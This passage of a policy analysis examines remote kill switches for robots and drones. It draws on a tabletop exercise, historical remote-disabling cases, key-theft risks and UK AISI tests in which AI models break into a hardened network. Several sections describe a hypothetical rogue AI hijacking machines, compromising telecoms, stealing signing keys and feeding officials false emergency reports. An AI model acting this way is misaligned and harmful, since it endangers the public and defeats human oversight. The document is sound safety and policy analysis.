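The participants mostly wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks. Neutralising the dangerous machines was one of the few measures that made sense whoever the attacker was. This is a point in favour of a kill switch, since officials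 could use it before they knew who was responsible.

But participants in all four runs doubted that the United States could carry out a large shutdown. They didn't know which systems were vulnerable, or how to stop the risky ones without stopping everything. They expected to need the cooperation of many companies, some of them abroad. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, in case attackers had already compromised the software. Two of the groups raised security and civil rights concerns about such switches.

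The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want than of what would work. Its designers chose a scenario in which AI escapes control, and no group had a kill switch to try. Smith and colleagues plan further runs that give participants some of the capabilities they asked for, which would be a more useful test.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab for the safety of physical AI, point out that shutting down a fleet today may mean sending people to warehouses, hospitals and private homes. A built-in remote switch would remove that delay, but it would need a permanent network connection, which they consider a security and privacy risk.

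### Captured weapons

Stolen weapons give a government far more time to respond than hijacked robots do. Jonathan Zittrain's 2014 essay in Scientific American responded to the fall of Mosul, the Iraqi city where the insurgent group ISIS had captured three army divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment, including helicopters and M1 Abrams tanks. ISIS used these weapons to take the Mosul Dam from outgunned Kurdish forces. The United States then launched air strikes against weapons it had supplied, and sent more weapons to the Kurds.

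Zittrain proposed that tanks and missiles with onboard electronics should need permissions that expire unless renewed by satellite. This would have suited Iraq in 2014 quite well. ISIS took Mosul in June and the Mosul Dam in August, so even a 30-day permission would have run out in between. Everyone knew ISIS had the tanks, and no one else needed them to keep running. But ISIS also had weeks of physical access in which to remove the switch, and the proposal would not have covered rifles, which have no electronics to lock.

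The essay considers three possible holders of the switch. The simplest is the army that receives the weapons, which could disable any it loses. In 2014 that would have meant relying on a government that had just lost three divisions' worth of equipment. The second is the supplier, in which case buyers could use American weapons only as long as Washington allowed it. Zittrain expected many buyers to go elsewhere, though some might find that only the United States was willing to sell to them. The third is the UN Security Council, which could trigger the switch by a vote. Russia or China would usually veto that, but the council had agreed on an arms embargo against al-Qaeda, which by association covered ISIS.

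Zittrain worried that a switch might fail when its holder needed it, or that an enemy might hack it and disable weapons in the middle of a battle. He also warned that governments might export more weapons if they believed they could turn them off later. If people then learned to bypass the switches, the world would have more working weapons than if nobody had built the switches.

### Which attackers would use machines with a switch?

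A lone criminal who wants to attack someone with a drone can buy one. The drone would have a kill switch, but the agency would have no reason to use it before the attack, when the drone belongs to a seemingly ordinary customer. The attack would probably be over before anyone reported it. The switch would be more useful against what Vermeer and colleagues call a "robot hijacker for hire", an AI agent that breaks into other people's machines for paying customers. One such service could cause many attacks, so investigators could notice a pattern.

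Organised groups have time to plan around the switch by buying older machines, removing the switch or assembling drones from parts. The RAND team accept that malicious builders might ignore restrictions on robots. But it is hard to build thousands of machines in secret, and police can trace parts to the buyer, so a group that wants large numbers or anonymity would do better to hijack machines fitted with the switch.

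The switch is useless against a foreign army's own drones, which wouldn't carry it. Vermeer and colleagues exclude from their analysis robots that a state builds and deploys in war. The switch could help if a foreign state hijacked machines already inside the country, as in the port scenario. It would be least reliable if the hostile state also had power over the manufacturer. Many of the leading humanoid makers are Chinese, and a maker acting on its government's orders could send the malicious update itself or could have built the switch to fail.

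A rogue AI, meaning one that acts outside anyone's control, starts without any machines. The quickest way to get some is to take over existing ones, most of which would have a switch, so the switch would be most useful early on. Once an AI has taken over factories, as in the second half of the RAND exercise, it may be able to build machines without one. Participants in one run also thought such an AI would probably have compromised much of the telecommunications network, which would have to carry the stop order. Expiring permissions would work better, but only if the AI hadn't stolen the signing key.

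### A rough estimate

Suppose that hijacked and misused machines would kill 1,000 people over some period if there were no kill switch. Assume that covered machines would cause 80% of those deaths, that the authorities detect 70% of the attacks, that 60% of the stop orders arrive in time, and that 90% of the switches work. The number of deaths prevented is

1,000 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 302

or about 30%. Each figure sounds respectable, yet together they leave about 700 people dead. The percentages are illustrative, and the result leaves out any harm that the switch itself causes. The table shows what would happen if one factor were perfect and the others stayed the same.

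| Factor | Assumed | Harm prevented if this factor were 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | 80% | 38% |
| Attacks detected | 70% | 43% |
| Orders in time | 60% | 50% |
| Switches that work | 90% | 34% |

The coverage figure is probably too high, because attackers can choose their machines. If 80% of all machines have a switch but attackers prefer the rest, those with a switch might cause only half of the harm, and the share of harm prevented would fall to 19%. Attackers who know about the switch would also try to disable it first, so tests on machines that haven't been tampered with would overstate how often it works.

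Timing is the least understood of the four factors. A regulator can count covered machines, engineers can test a sample of switches, and security teams can stage attacks to see how many the authorities notice. It is much harder to learn how fast a real attacker would move and how long officials would hesitate.

The share of harm a kill switch can prevent depends heavily on how long the attack lasts. Suppose the harm is spread evenly over the attack, the order takes effect after 57 minutes, and the switch prevents about half of the harm still to come. If the attack lasts an hour, only 5% of the harm remains, and the switch prevents about 2.5% of the total. If it lasts a day, 96% remains, and the switch prevents about 48%. A kill switch is therefore much better suited to captured tanks or a long terror campaign than to a sudden mass hijacking, which is the reason people usually give for having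 one.

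## What has happened when machines were disabled from afar?

The real case most like that of the captured tanks in Iraq involves combine harvesters, and a dealer seems to have controlled the switch. A manufacturer's automatic check has also stopped machines in people's homes, and intruders have taken over equipment through its controllers. The best-known disputes involving governments rest on weaker evidence, such as a test of what a manufacturer could do or an unconfirmed suspicion.

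| Case | Who had control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Farm machinery, Ukraine, 2022 | The dealer or the maker | Reported use, from one source |
| iPhones, 2014 | The owner | Reported fall in theft, without figures |
| Solar inverters, United States, 2024 | The maker | Machines stopped after an automatic check |
| Supermarket freezers, France, 2026 | Unidentified intruders | Actual attack on about 400 stores |
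| Electric buses, Norway, 2025 | The maker | Capability found in a test |
| Exported F-35 fighters, 2025 | The US government | No sign of a switch, but extensive control over parts and data |
| Foreign robots and inverters, United States, 2026 | Makers, perhaps under their governments' orders | Security flaws, but no known shutdown by a foreign state |

### Stolen harvesters and stolen phones

In spring 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 machines from a John Deere dealership, emptying it, and sent some of them about 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya. The machines included combine harvesters worth $300,000 each. Fylyppov and Lister, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, reported for CNN that the thieves couldn't use the equipment because someone had locked it remotely. GPS tracking showed that some machines had reached the village of Zakhan-Yurt,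 and according to Mezha they seem to have ended up on a farm near Grozny.

The whole account comes from one Ukrainian businessman, whom CNN did not name. The trade magazine Farm Equipment (2022) reported that the dealer, Agrotek, locked the machines. It is unclear whether Agrotek needed John Deere's help, so a local firm, an American manufacturer or both could have held the kill switch.

If the account is right, the conditions were close to ideal for a remote lock. The dealer knew which machines were missing, and no innocent person was relying on them. The thieves took weeks to remove everything, so a day's delay in sending the command would hardly have mattered. Even so, the lock did not prevent the theft or bring anything back, and the thieves could still sell a locked harvester for parts. The lock also did not depend on a government, and it worked even though the Ukrainian state had lost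 control of the city. One concern is that a company able to lock a harvester in Chechnya can presumably also lock one on a customer's farm.

Phones are the usual example of a remote lock that works. Zittrain wrote in a Scientific American essay that iPhone theft had "plummeted" in 2014 after Apple let owners disable a lost or stolen phone. The essay gives no figures, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the lock caused the fall. Thieves may have switched to other brands, or the police may have got better at catching people who resell phones. A fair test would compare phones with and without the lock in the same cities over the same months.

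The lock plausibly helped, because a phone that nobody can use is hard to sell. But that reasoning applies to people who steal for money. A lock would be a much weaker deterrent to someone who hijacks delivery robots to hurt pedestrians, because they don't care about resale value. The phone's owner also controls the iPhone lock, so its success at most supports giving robot owners a similar lock and provides little evidence about a central one.

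### The solar inverters that failed a check

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes and the grid use. On 15 November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States, according to BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* (2024). Deye told a German news site that it had not controlled them remotely. According to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, the company said that its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised and that "a few" in the United States had failed the check. It said no other region was affected.

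Deye said that using inverters without certification to American standards could be dangerous, and its contracts forbid distributors to sell them in the United States. But the check stopped the inverters of households that may not have known about the contracts, and did nothing to the distributors that had violated their contracts.

Those households then had trouble finding anyone to help. Deye said it could not support the devices because it didn't sell inverters in the United States, and recommended contacting the vendor or Deye itself for approval. The error message directed owners to Sol-Ark, an American company whose own inverters contain Deye hardware and software. Sol-Ark said it had not sold the affected inverters and had no control over Deye, but it offered the owners a possible solution.

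Of these cases, this one is most like an expiring permission, and a government scheme could easily repeat the failure. If an importer forgot to register a batch of care robots, the agency's computer might not renew their permissions, and the robots would stop working in their owners' homes. No official would have to target those owners, because whoever wrote the renewal rule would already have decided that unregistered robots should stop. Such a scheme would need a grace period and a helpline that can restart a machine within hours.

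### Freezers at 50°C

On the night of 11 October 2026, intruders remotely switched the freezers in roughly 400 French supermarkets to defrost and held them there. *Who can switch off the equipment your business runs on?* (Heaton, 2026) reports that freezers at one chain, Intermarché, stayed at 50°C for six hours. The chain threw away all the affected food, and some stores had small fires. Two shops in Alsace lost €270,000 between them.

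The attack hit competing chains, including Carrefour and Monoprix, because they used the same kind of equipment. Most of the refrigeration controllers came from the Danish firm Danfoss, and Intermarché's owner said that Danfoss, not the stores, managed them. Security researchers had already shown with lawnmowers and vacuum cleaners that one weakness can give an attacker access to a whole fleet. In France somebody used this kind of access to do damage at hundreds of sites in one night, which makes the threat of mass hijacking much less hypothetical.

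The case also supports keeping any government switch as narrow as possible. If the intruders had only been able to turn the freezers off, the food would have thawed slowly and staff might have saved some of it. They did much more damage by running the normal defrost function at the wrong time. The equivalent on a robot would be the power to steer it or change its software.

Danfoss says most of the affected units were older models that it no longer updated. It had phased out one model in 2016 and stopped supporting another in 2021. Supermarkets kept using the units because they still cooled food. A switch built into a tractor or an industrial robot would face the same problem, since the machine may still be in use after its maker stops providing security updates. The law would have to specify who maintains the switch when the machine is 15 years old.

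Intermarché limited the damage by urgently disconnecting another 100 stores from the internet. This was sensible, but disconnecting a fleet of robots would also block a government's stop command, and only expiring permissions could then halt them.

### Buses inside a mountain

Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the neighbouring county of Akershus, tested whether someone could stop a bus from afar, though nobody had yet done so in Norway. It took a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL into an isolated space inside a mountain. *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, which Ruter published in late October 2025, describes the results.

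The Chinese bus could receive software over the air, but the Dutch one could not. Yutong had access to the system that controls the Chinese bus's battery and power supply, through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures out. The experts also found weaknesses in a Chinese update-distribution platform whose clients include Yutong, and the provider has since dealt with them.

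Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, the interface and diagnostics but not the systems that control the vehicle.

The two accounts conflict on whether the connection reaches any important part of the bus. Ruter's is more convincing, because its experts examined a real bus, and a company that asks for permission may still be able to act without it. But the test showed only a capability, not that Yutong had ever stopped a bus or planned to.

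Ruter kept its buses. Each bus has only one link to the outside world, which makes it easy to isolate, so Ruter began adding a mechanism that delays incoming signals and lets staff inspect updates before they reach the bus. It also promised firewalls and stricter requirements for future purchases. Such filtering is a reasonable defence against a manufacturer the operator doesn't fully trust, but it would work equally well against a government's stop command. A law requiring a central kill switch would have to forbid owners from filtering that command or put the switch on a separate channel they can't interfere with.

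The security firm Jakkaru found a more dangerous weakness in small inverters from the Chinese maker AP Systems. In Norway the worry was about the maker, but this flaw could have let outsiders act without the maker's consent. They could have taken over the devices through the internet and shut down tens of thousands at once, according to pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026). AP Systems fixed the flaw after Jakkaru reported it.

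### Can the United States switch off an ally's F-35?

In March 2025, the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. European newspapers began to ask whether it could also disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to allies. Fortune (2025) reported that Canada and several European countries were reconsidering the jet. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the Pentagon office that runs the programme replied, "There is no kill switch". Belgium's defence chief had seen no indication of one, and the Swiss defence department said that nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics from outside.

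There is no public evidence that these denials are false. But TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* argues that Washington could ground the jets fairly soon by withdrawing its support. Many of the electronic components come in sealed units that only designated facilities may open and repair. Before each mission, the jet also receives data about enemy air defences, which it uses to plot a route where radar is least likely to detect it. This data depends on work done in the United States, and American policy prevents most customers from testing it independently elsewhere. If support ended, the fleet would shrink as its owner stripped some jets for parts to repair others, and the remaining jets would be easier to shoot down without fresh data.

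In effect, each buyer depends on the United States to keep sending shipments and data files, although nobody knows exactly how long the aircraft could keep flying without them. Israel is the only customer to have negotiated away most of this dependence. It can install its own software, do its own heavy maintenance and fly without the American logistics network, though it still needs parts from abroad.

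The United States and its partners expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme in 2019 after it bought Russian S-400 air defence missiles, and they blocked the delivery of jets that Turkey had paid for. Turkey never received the jets, so this was not remote disabling, but it shows that a supplier may withhold a machine from an ally over a political dispute.

A buyer can do little to confirm that a jet with millions of lines of code has no kill switch, and a government that had hidden one would also deny it. If a law required switches in exported robots or drones, buyers would know they were there, which would probably hurt the exporter. The reaction to a mere rumour of a switch in the F-35 supports Zittrain's prediction that many buyers would go elsewhere.

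Some buyers would stay with a supplier they distrust because they have no good alternative. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the British think tank RUSI, estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35. He also pointed out that a country relying on the United States for its targeting, communications and munitions has bigger problems than the jet's data files. Civilian robots have more suppliers, so buyers who distrust one could more easily switch to another.

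### The American ban on foreign robots and inverters

On 28 July 2026, the US government acted on a similar fear about imported machines. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" and "foreign-produced power inverters" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models of listed equipment cannot get the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone can sell them in the United States.

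The ban applies to robots from every foreign country, although most of the concern was about Chinese humanoids and robot dogs. A robot is exempt if it is made in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of its total component cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that the ban covers mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (two kilograms) and have a sensor, a network connection and control software. These include pavement delivery robots and many household robots. The ban does not cover cars, medical robots or fixed factory arms. The FCC had already listed foreign drones in December 2025.

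The restrictions amount to less than a full ban. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), people can keep the machines they have, shops can still sell models that are already authorised, and this rule does not limit what federal agencies can buy. The Department of War can also exempt particular robots. In August the FCC (2026) narrowed the inverter rule to models that work in parallel with the grid and can communicate, since failures in other inverters would have only local effects.

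The official reasons come from a panel of national security agencies that the White House convened. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) quotes its findings. The panel warned that hostile actors could use data from foreign robots to spy on Americans or to "remotely commandeer the robots", and that foreign firms might be able to "turn off the inverters". Martin (2026), in *Foreign Inverter Ban*, quotes a further warning that manufacturers might push extra power into the grid, which could damage equipment and cause an outage. The panel also objected on economic grounds to the country depending on foreign suppliers for either product.

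None of the incidents that the panel cited for robots was a shutdown by a foreign state. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) lists three:

- a flaw that exposed cameras, microphones and home maps on thousands of household robots, discovered in early 2026;
- a way to take over Unitree robots and look for others nearby, published in September 2025;
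- a possible built-in backdoor in four-legged robots, reported in April 2025.

The backdoor comes closest to evidence of intent, because someone had put a hidden remote-access service into the product. But Andreas Makris, one of the two researchers who found it, could not say whether the maker, Unitree, had meant to spy on anyone or whether the cause was "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming" (Axios, *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, 2025).

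The evidence on inverters is no stronger. After reports in 2025 of unexplained communication equipment in Chinese models, American national laboratories inspected about 30 inverters. pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) says that two communicated in ways that differed from their documentation, but the inspectors judged both cases harmless. Finding no malicious devices in a sample this small is statistically compatible with nearly 10% of all inverters containing one, even if the laboratories chose the sample at random and would have recognised any such device. The Deye inverters did stop, but the company attributed this to certification, and nobody has shown that Beijing was involved.

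A lack of past shutdowns is weak evidence of safety. A state that wanted to black out an enemy's grid would save the switch for a war, because using it once would prompt everyone to remove it. A government can therefore reasonably worry about the capability itself.

Security does not explain the whole policy. An applicant for an exemption must disclose its owners and suppliers and present a plan to manufacture in the United States. Stoel Rives' *It Happened* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the inverter rules, notes that the process includes no code audit and no way to prove that nobody can manipulate the device remotely. A company could therefore qualify by promising to build a factory while keeping the same remote connection. The European Union took a narrower measure, barring EU funds from supporting energy projects that use Chinese inverters, according to PV Tech's *US government bans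 foreign-produced inverters* (2026).

Under the FCC's existing rules, listing the robots would have blocked even security patches for those already in use. The FCC waived that restriction on the same day, until at least 1 January 2029, for updates that protect consumers. Foreign manufacturers can therefore keep sending software to robots in American homes through the kind of channel that the panel considered dangerous, but closing it would have left known security holes that others could exploit.

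Governments evidently see a switch held by another state as a threat even when nobody has used it. Citizens could judge a switch held by their own government the same way. The comparison isn't exact, because citizens may be able to vote their government out or take it to court, and they have no such power over a foreign manufacturer. How much that difference matters depends on whether elections and courts still work when the government is tempted to use the switch.

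### The missing case

No government in these cases stopped its own citizens' machines during an attack. Some governments have shut down their citizens' internet access, but that doesn't show what would happen if thousands of moving machines had to brake or land. The freezer attack was about as sudden as a mass hijacking of robots would be, but no authority had a kill switch to use.

There is no record of how long officials would take to order a stop, or how many machines that had not been hijacked they would halt along with those that had. The cases also can't be used to estimate how often governments would abuse this power, because abuse is less likely to come to light. Companies and researchers publicise flaws, and victims notice when their freezers fail, but a government that had secretly disabled a critic's car would have good reason to let the owner think the battery had failed.

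A regulator could gather some of the missing evidence by running drills. It could ask a few fleet operators to volunteer their robots, stage a hijacking without warning the officials on duty, and measure the time until the last robot stopped. Drills would replace the guesses about speed with data, but they would provide much less evidence of how the same officials would behave if the robots belonged to the government's opponents.

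## Could someone other than the government seize or defeat the switch?

Whoever controls the private key can stop every covered machine, because a robot cannot distinguish an official's command from one sent by a thief who has stolen the key. If the agency can also update the machines, whoever controls the update key can redirect them. This makes a central switch a *single point of failure*, a part whose loss brings down the whole system.

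An attacker may not need to copy the key if they can bribe an employee or deceive an official into approving a false order. Petrie, who designed the licensing scheme for AI chips, warns that an employee of the chip maker could slip in altered software. If machines need permissions that expire, an attacker can stop them without any key by keeping the issuing service offline until then.

### The largest possible loss

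Suppose, for illustration, that ten makers have each sold 100,000 robots. Without a common switch, an attacker who breaks into one maker's update servers gets 100,000 robots, and needs ten break-ins to get all one million. If a government agency holds the key to a common switch, the attacker can get them all by stealing that key. Suppose also that each maker has a 2% chance per year of losing control of its fleet, while the agency is more careful and has a 0.2% chance per year of losing its key.

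| | No common switch | Common switch |
|---|---|---|
| Most robots lost in one break-in | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average number lost per year | 20,000 | 22,000 |
| Chance per year that one break-in takes all of them | None | 0.2% |
| The same chance over 20 years | None | About 4% |

The switch raises the average loss by only 10%, before counting any hijackings it stops. If it stopped a fifth of the attacks on makers' fleets, the average loss would be lower than without the switch. But the average understates the danger, because losing all the robots at once is worse than losing a tenth of them ten times. A hospital whose robots stop can borrow another maker's, unless every maker's robots have stopped too.

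The danger also depends on what the attacker can make the robots do. A thief with only the stop key can stop a million robots, whereas a hijacker in one maker's update servers can make 100,000 robots attack people, which may well be worse. If the agency also holds an update key, a single theft could let someone make a million robots attack people. The RAND researchers feared this kind of disaster from a malicious software update, and giving the agency an update key as a safety measure would make it easier to cause.

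Today's fleets are less separate than those in the example. Competing French supermarkets lost their freezers on the same night because they used the same kind of controller, and robots from different makers may share chips or AI models. A compulsory switch would add another shared part to every machine. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises this problem for proposed security hardware on AI chips. A state that secretly found a flaw in the hardware might rapidly compromise a very large number of devices, and rivals might take drastic steps to prevent that.

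### The off switch in the electricity meter

In *Who Controls the off Switch?* (2010), Cambridge security researchers Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria examined a similar problem with electricity. Energy companies were starting to install hundreds of millions of smart meters that they could switch off remotely. Anderson and Fuloria argued that this created a serious national vulnerability.

Anderson and Fuloria argue that an attacker who wants to cripple a country would ideally cut off its electricity, since almost everything else soon stops too. Previously the attacker had to strike power stations or the grid, which were increasingly well defended. A switch in every electricity meter lets the attacker cut off customers without striking the power stations. The attacker might be a hostile government agency, a terrorist organisation or a militant environmental group. Anderson and Fuloria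 attribute the weakness to the combination of commands that cut the supply, software that runs in the meters, and keys that authenticate both.

*Smart meter security*, a later survey by Anderson and Fuloria, points out that an attacker might not need to steal the keys. Modern meters could support as many as 200 instructions, and flaws in the upgrade or billing systems might also let an attacker cut the supply. This is a good reason to give a robot's safety chip as few instructions as possible.

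The energy companies wanted the switch to deal with customers who didn't pay. Without it, a company had to get a court order and send a team to fit a prepayment meter. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), the Cambridge researchers' announcement of their paper, explains that a remote switch would spare them the court orders. The companies would save money on bad debts while the whole country bore the risk of a blackout, so they had too little reason to pay for good security.

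In *Data Privacy and Security for Smart Meters*, a reply to a British government consultation, Anderson, Fuloria and Leverett asked for a way to correct incentives where the party best able to prevent a failure was not liable for it. A robot kill switch would need a similar correction. The agency would guard the key, but robot owners and the people they serve would suffer if someone stole it. Makers would pay for the safety chip and gain little from making it secure. If the agency had to compensate owners for wrongful stops, including those caused by a thief, it would have a stronger reason to protect the key.

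The same reply warns that a centralised system would be "much more vulnerable than more distributed systems". Britain planned to have one licensed company control about 50 million electricity and gas meters. According to the headline of Techdirt's *UK Government Says Smart Meters Can Definitely Be Trusted*, the government answered doubters by saying that GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, had designed the security. Anderson and colleagues had objected to this kind of secrecy, arguing that attackers could study meters made by the million and would eventually find the flaws, so it was better for outside experts to find them before the launch.

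Anderson and Fuloria proposed two main remedies, according to The Register's *Smart meters pose hacker kill-switch risk, warn boffins* (2010). One was a local override, so people on the spot could undo a remote command. The other was shared control, so no single party could give the command alone. Without an override, recovery would be slow. In their survey, they expected that a government would have to let any competent person bypass dead meters, and that contractors might spend a year or more visiting every home.

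All of this describes a vulnerability, not an actual attack. The comparison with robots is also imperfect, because almost every household depends on electricity and few people yet depend on a robot. Road vehicles are a closer match, because shops would start to run out of food within days if someone stopped every lorry in a country.

### From meters to chips and robots

Sastry and colleagues cite Anderson and Fuloria when they discuss remote switches on AI chips. Sastry's group warns that malicious people, or even an AI system with harmful goals, could use such a switch to disable computing infrastructure, which could cause large financial losses and might endanger lives. They think remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and that it should focus on situations that need a rapid response.

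The warning about AI systems complicates the safety case, because one of the main uses of a kill switch is to stop machines controlled by a rogue AI. An AI that stole the key could instead stop the machines people were using against it.

Sastry and colleagues also point out that information collected for oversight can attract attackers. An agency that wants to stop particular robots needs a register of who owns which ones. Even if the agency never lost its key, a burglar could use a stolen copy of the register to find out which warehouses rely on security robots.

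Akalin and Giaretta argue more broadly that it is "virtually impossible" to design a backdoor that admits only legitimate users, because keys can leak and access controls can fail. An intruder could use a robot to spy on a patient and, in the worst case, to hurt one. Their argument concerns a European proposal, nicknamed Chat Control, to scan messages for child sexual abuse material. The Council of the European Union dropped compulsory scanning from its position in late 2025, but Akalin and Giaretta think the remaining duties still push companies to monitor their users, possibly through robots too.

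The argument against message scanning applies only partly to a kill switch. A stop receiver only has to check a short signed order, so an attacker has far fewer ways to exploit it than a scanner that must process private conversations and report some of them. Phone makers also send signed updates to enormous numbers of devices, which shows that a channel reserved for one key holder can be useful despite the risk.

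Akalin and Giaretta make a stronger point when they warn that makers could present hidden access, such as the built-in keys in Unitree's robots, as compliance with the law. If the law required a remote channel in every robot, an inspector who found one would have less reason to be suspicious.

### How well AI systems break into networks

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) said the main objection to remotely disabling AI chips was political rather than technical, because many states would reject such a concentration of power. The technical objection has since become considerably stronger.

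On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test for AI models. The test simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, it contained no deliberate weakness for the models to find. The testers told the models to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and gave them no further guidance.

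*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models solved the Zero Energy cyber test every time they completed a run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and one run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 78%, but even that rate would be alarming against a network that held a national key.

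Progress has been fast. The first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, Claude Mythos Preview, did so only in April. The newer models also formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no security team and nobody to respond to the intrusion. Some standard defences were off, the software lacked recent patches, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI thinks bigger budgets or a human guide could improve the models' results.

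Real attackers often succeed with basic methods. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that models from four leading companies reached real systems during security tests over the summer, in most cases by basic means such as exposed login details. A careless agency could therefore lose its key to an attacker who has no new techniques.

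### Would an offline key be safe?

An agency could keep the stop key in a guarded room, on a device with no network connection. Officials would carry each order to the device, read it on the screen before signing, and carry the signed order out.

Zero Energy doesn't test this arrangement, because the models started with a connection to the network they attacked and an offline device has none. The test also had no active defenders, so the results can't show how the models would do against them. An alert team would have plenty of time to notice a 15-hour break-in, but nobody knows how often the models would have escaped detection.

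The results matter more for the computers around the key than for the key itself. Officials would rely on reports and lists on ordinary networked computers to decide which machines to stop. An AI that controlled those computers couldn't forge a signature, but it might show the officials convincing reports of an emergency that didn't exist. Storing the key offline makes it much harder to steal, but the officials would still need another way to check the facts, such as phoning the fleet operators.

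Expiring permissions are harder to protect. If a million robots each renew a permission every 24 hours, the agency has to produce an average of about 12 signatures a second. Nobody can do that by carrying files into a guarded room, so the renewal key has to be on a connected computer. The NCSC responded to AISI's results by urging organisations to expose less to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A renewal service goes against that advice because every robot in the country must be able to reach it.

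The agency could limit the damage by using an online key only to renew permissions and a separate offline key to sign stop orders. Someone who stole the online key could keep hijacked robots running but couldn't order healthy ones to stop. An attacker who shut down the renewal service could still stop them all within a day.

### Owners who remove the switch

Some owners will want to remove the switch. A farmer may worry about a false stop at harvest time, and a criminal may want a drone that the police can't disable. Some of them will succeed, so the useful questions are how many machines keep a working switch and how much it costs to remove one.

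The cost of defeating the switch depends on whether people can share what they learn. Suppose it takes $200,000 of expert work to defeat the switch on one model of drone, and $50 of labour for each drone after that. A gang that wants to disable the switches on ten drones would pay about $20,000 per drone. If someone sells the service to 10,000 owners, the cost falls to $70 per drone.

Prepayment meters in South Africa shared a design flaw that customers in Soweto discovered and used to get free credit. Anderson and Fuloria report that the utilities learned of the fraud only when customers began interfering with power lines to trigger the flaw. Fixing it required physically replacing 55,000 meters.

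Better hardware can make a switch harder to defeat. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of independent security blocks across an AI chip, so that an attacker can't defeat the switch at a single point. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, a small fraction of the transistors in a large AI chip. This design makes sense when the chip is the valuable part. But much of a drone's value is in its motors, battery and frame, and these can work with a different chip. Someone could remove the switch by replacing the chip, so an expensive protected chip would do less to keep switches on cheap drones.

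If some ordinary owners removed their switches, the defence against mass hijacking would not be badly weakened. In the earlier estimate, machines with a switch caused 80% of the harm, and the scheme prevented 30% of all harm. If a tenth of those machines lost their switches, that share would fall to 72% and the harm prevented to 27%. For harm caused by criminals who use their own machines, the share could fall close to zero. The law could still make their plans more expensive and give the police grounds to seize a machine without a switch.

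The removal rate would also depend on how the agency behaved. If a mistake or a theft stopped thousands of working tractors, many farmers would probably look for someone to remove the switch.

### What the defences cost

Keeping keys offline delays orders. In the earlier example of a one-hour attack, an order that took effect after 57 minutes prevented only 2.5% of the harm. If officials had needed another half hour to reach the guarded room, the order would have prevented none. They could sign some orders in advance and lock them in a safe, but anyone who opened the safe could use those orders without the key.

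The agency could use a separate key for each maker's robots. With ten keys, a thief who stole one could stop at most 100,000 robots instead of a million. But if each key has the same 0.2% chance of theft per year, the chance of losing at least one rises to about 2%, and the average loss stays the same. The agency would also have to keep the keys in different places with different staff, since thieves could otherwise take all ten in one break-in. If an attack hit every make of robot, officials would need ten signatures instead of one to stop them all.

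A rate limit restricts how many machines the holder can stop in a given time. It has to be somewhere an attacker can't change it, such as inside the signing device. If the device could approve stops for only 1,000 robots a minute, an intruder who was able to use it would need almost 17 hours to stop a million, and the agency would have time to intervene. The limit wouldn't help if the intruder copied the key and used it elsewhere. It would also slow the agency just as much in a real mass hijacking, so it would have to be loose enough to allow a useful response.

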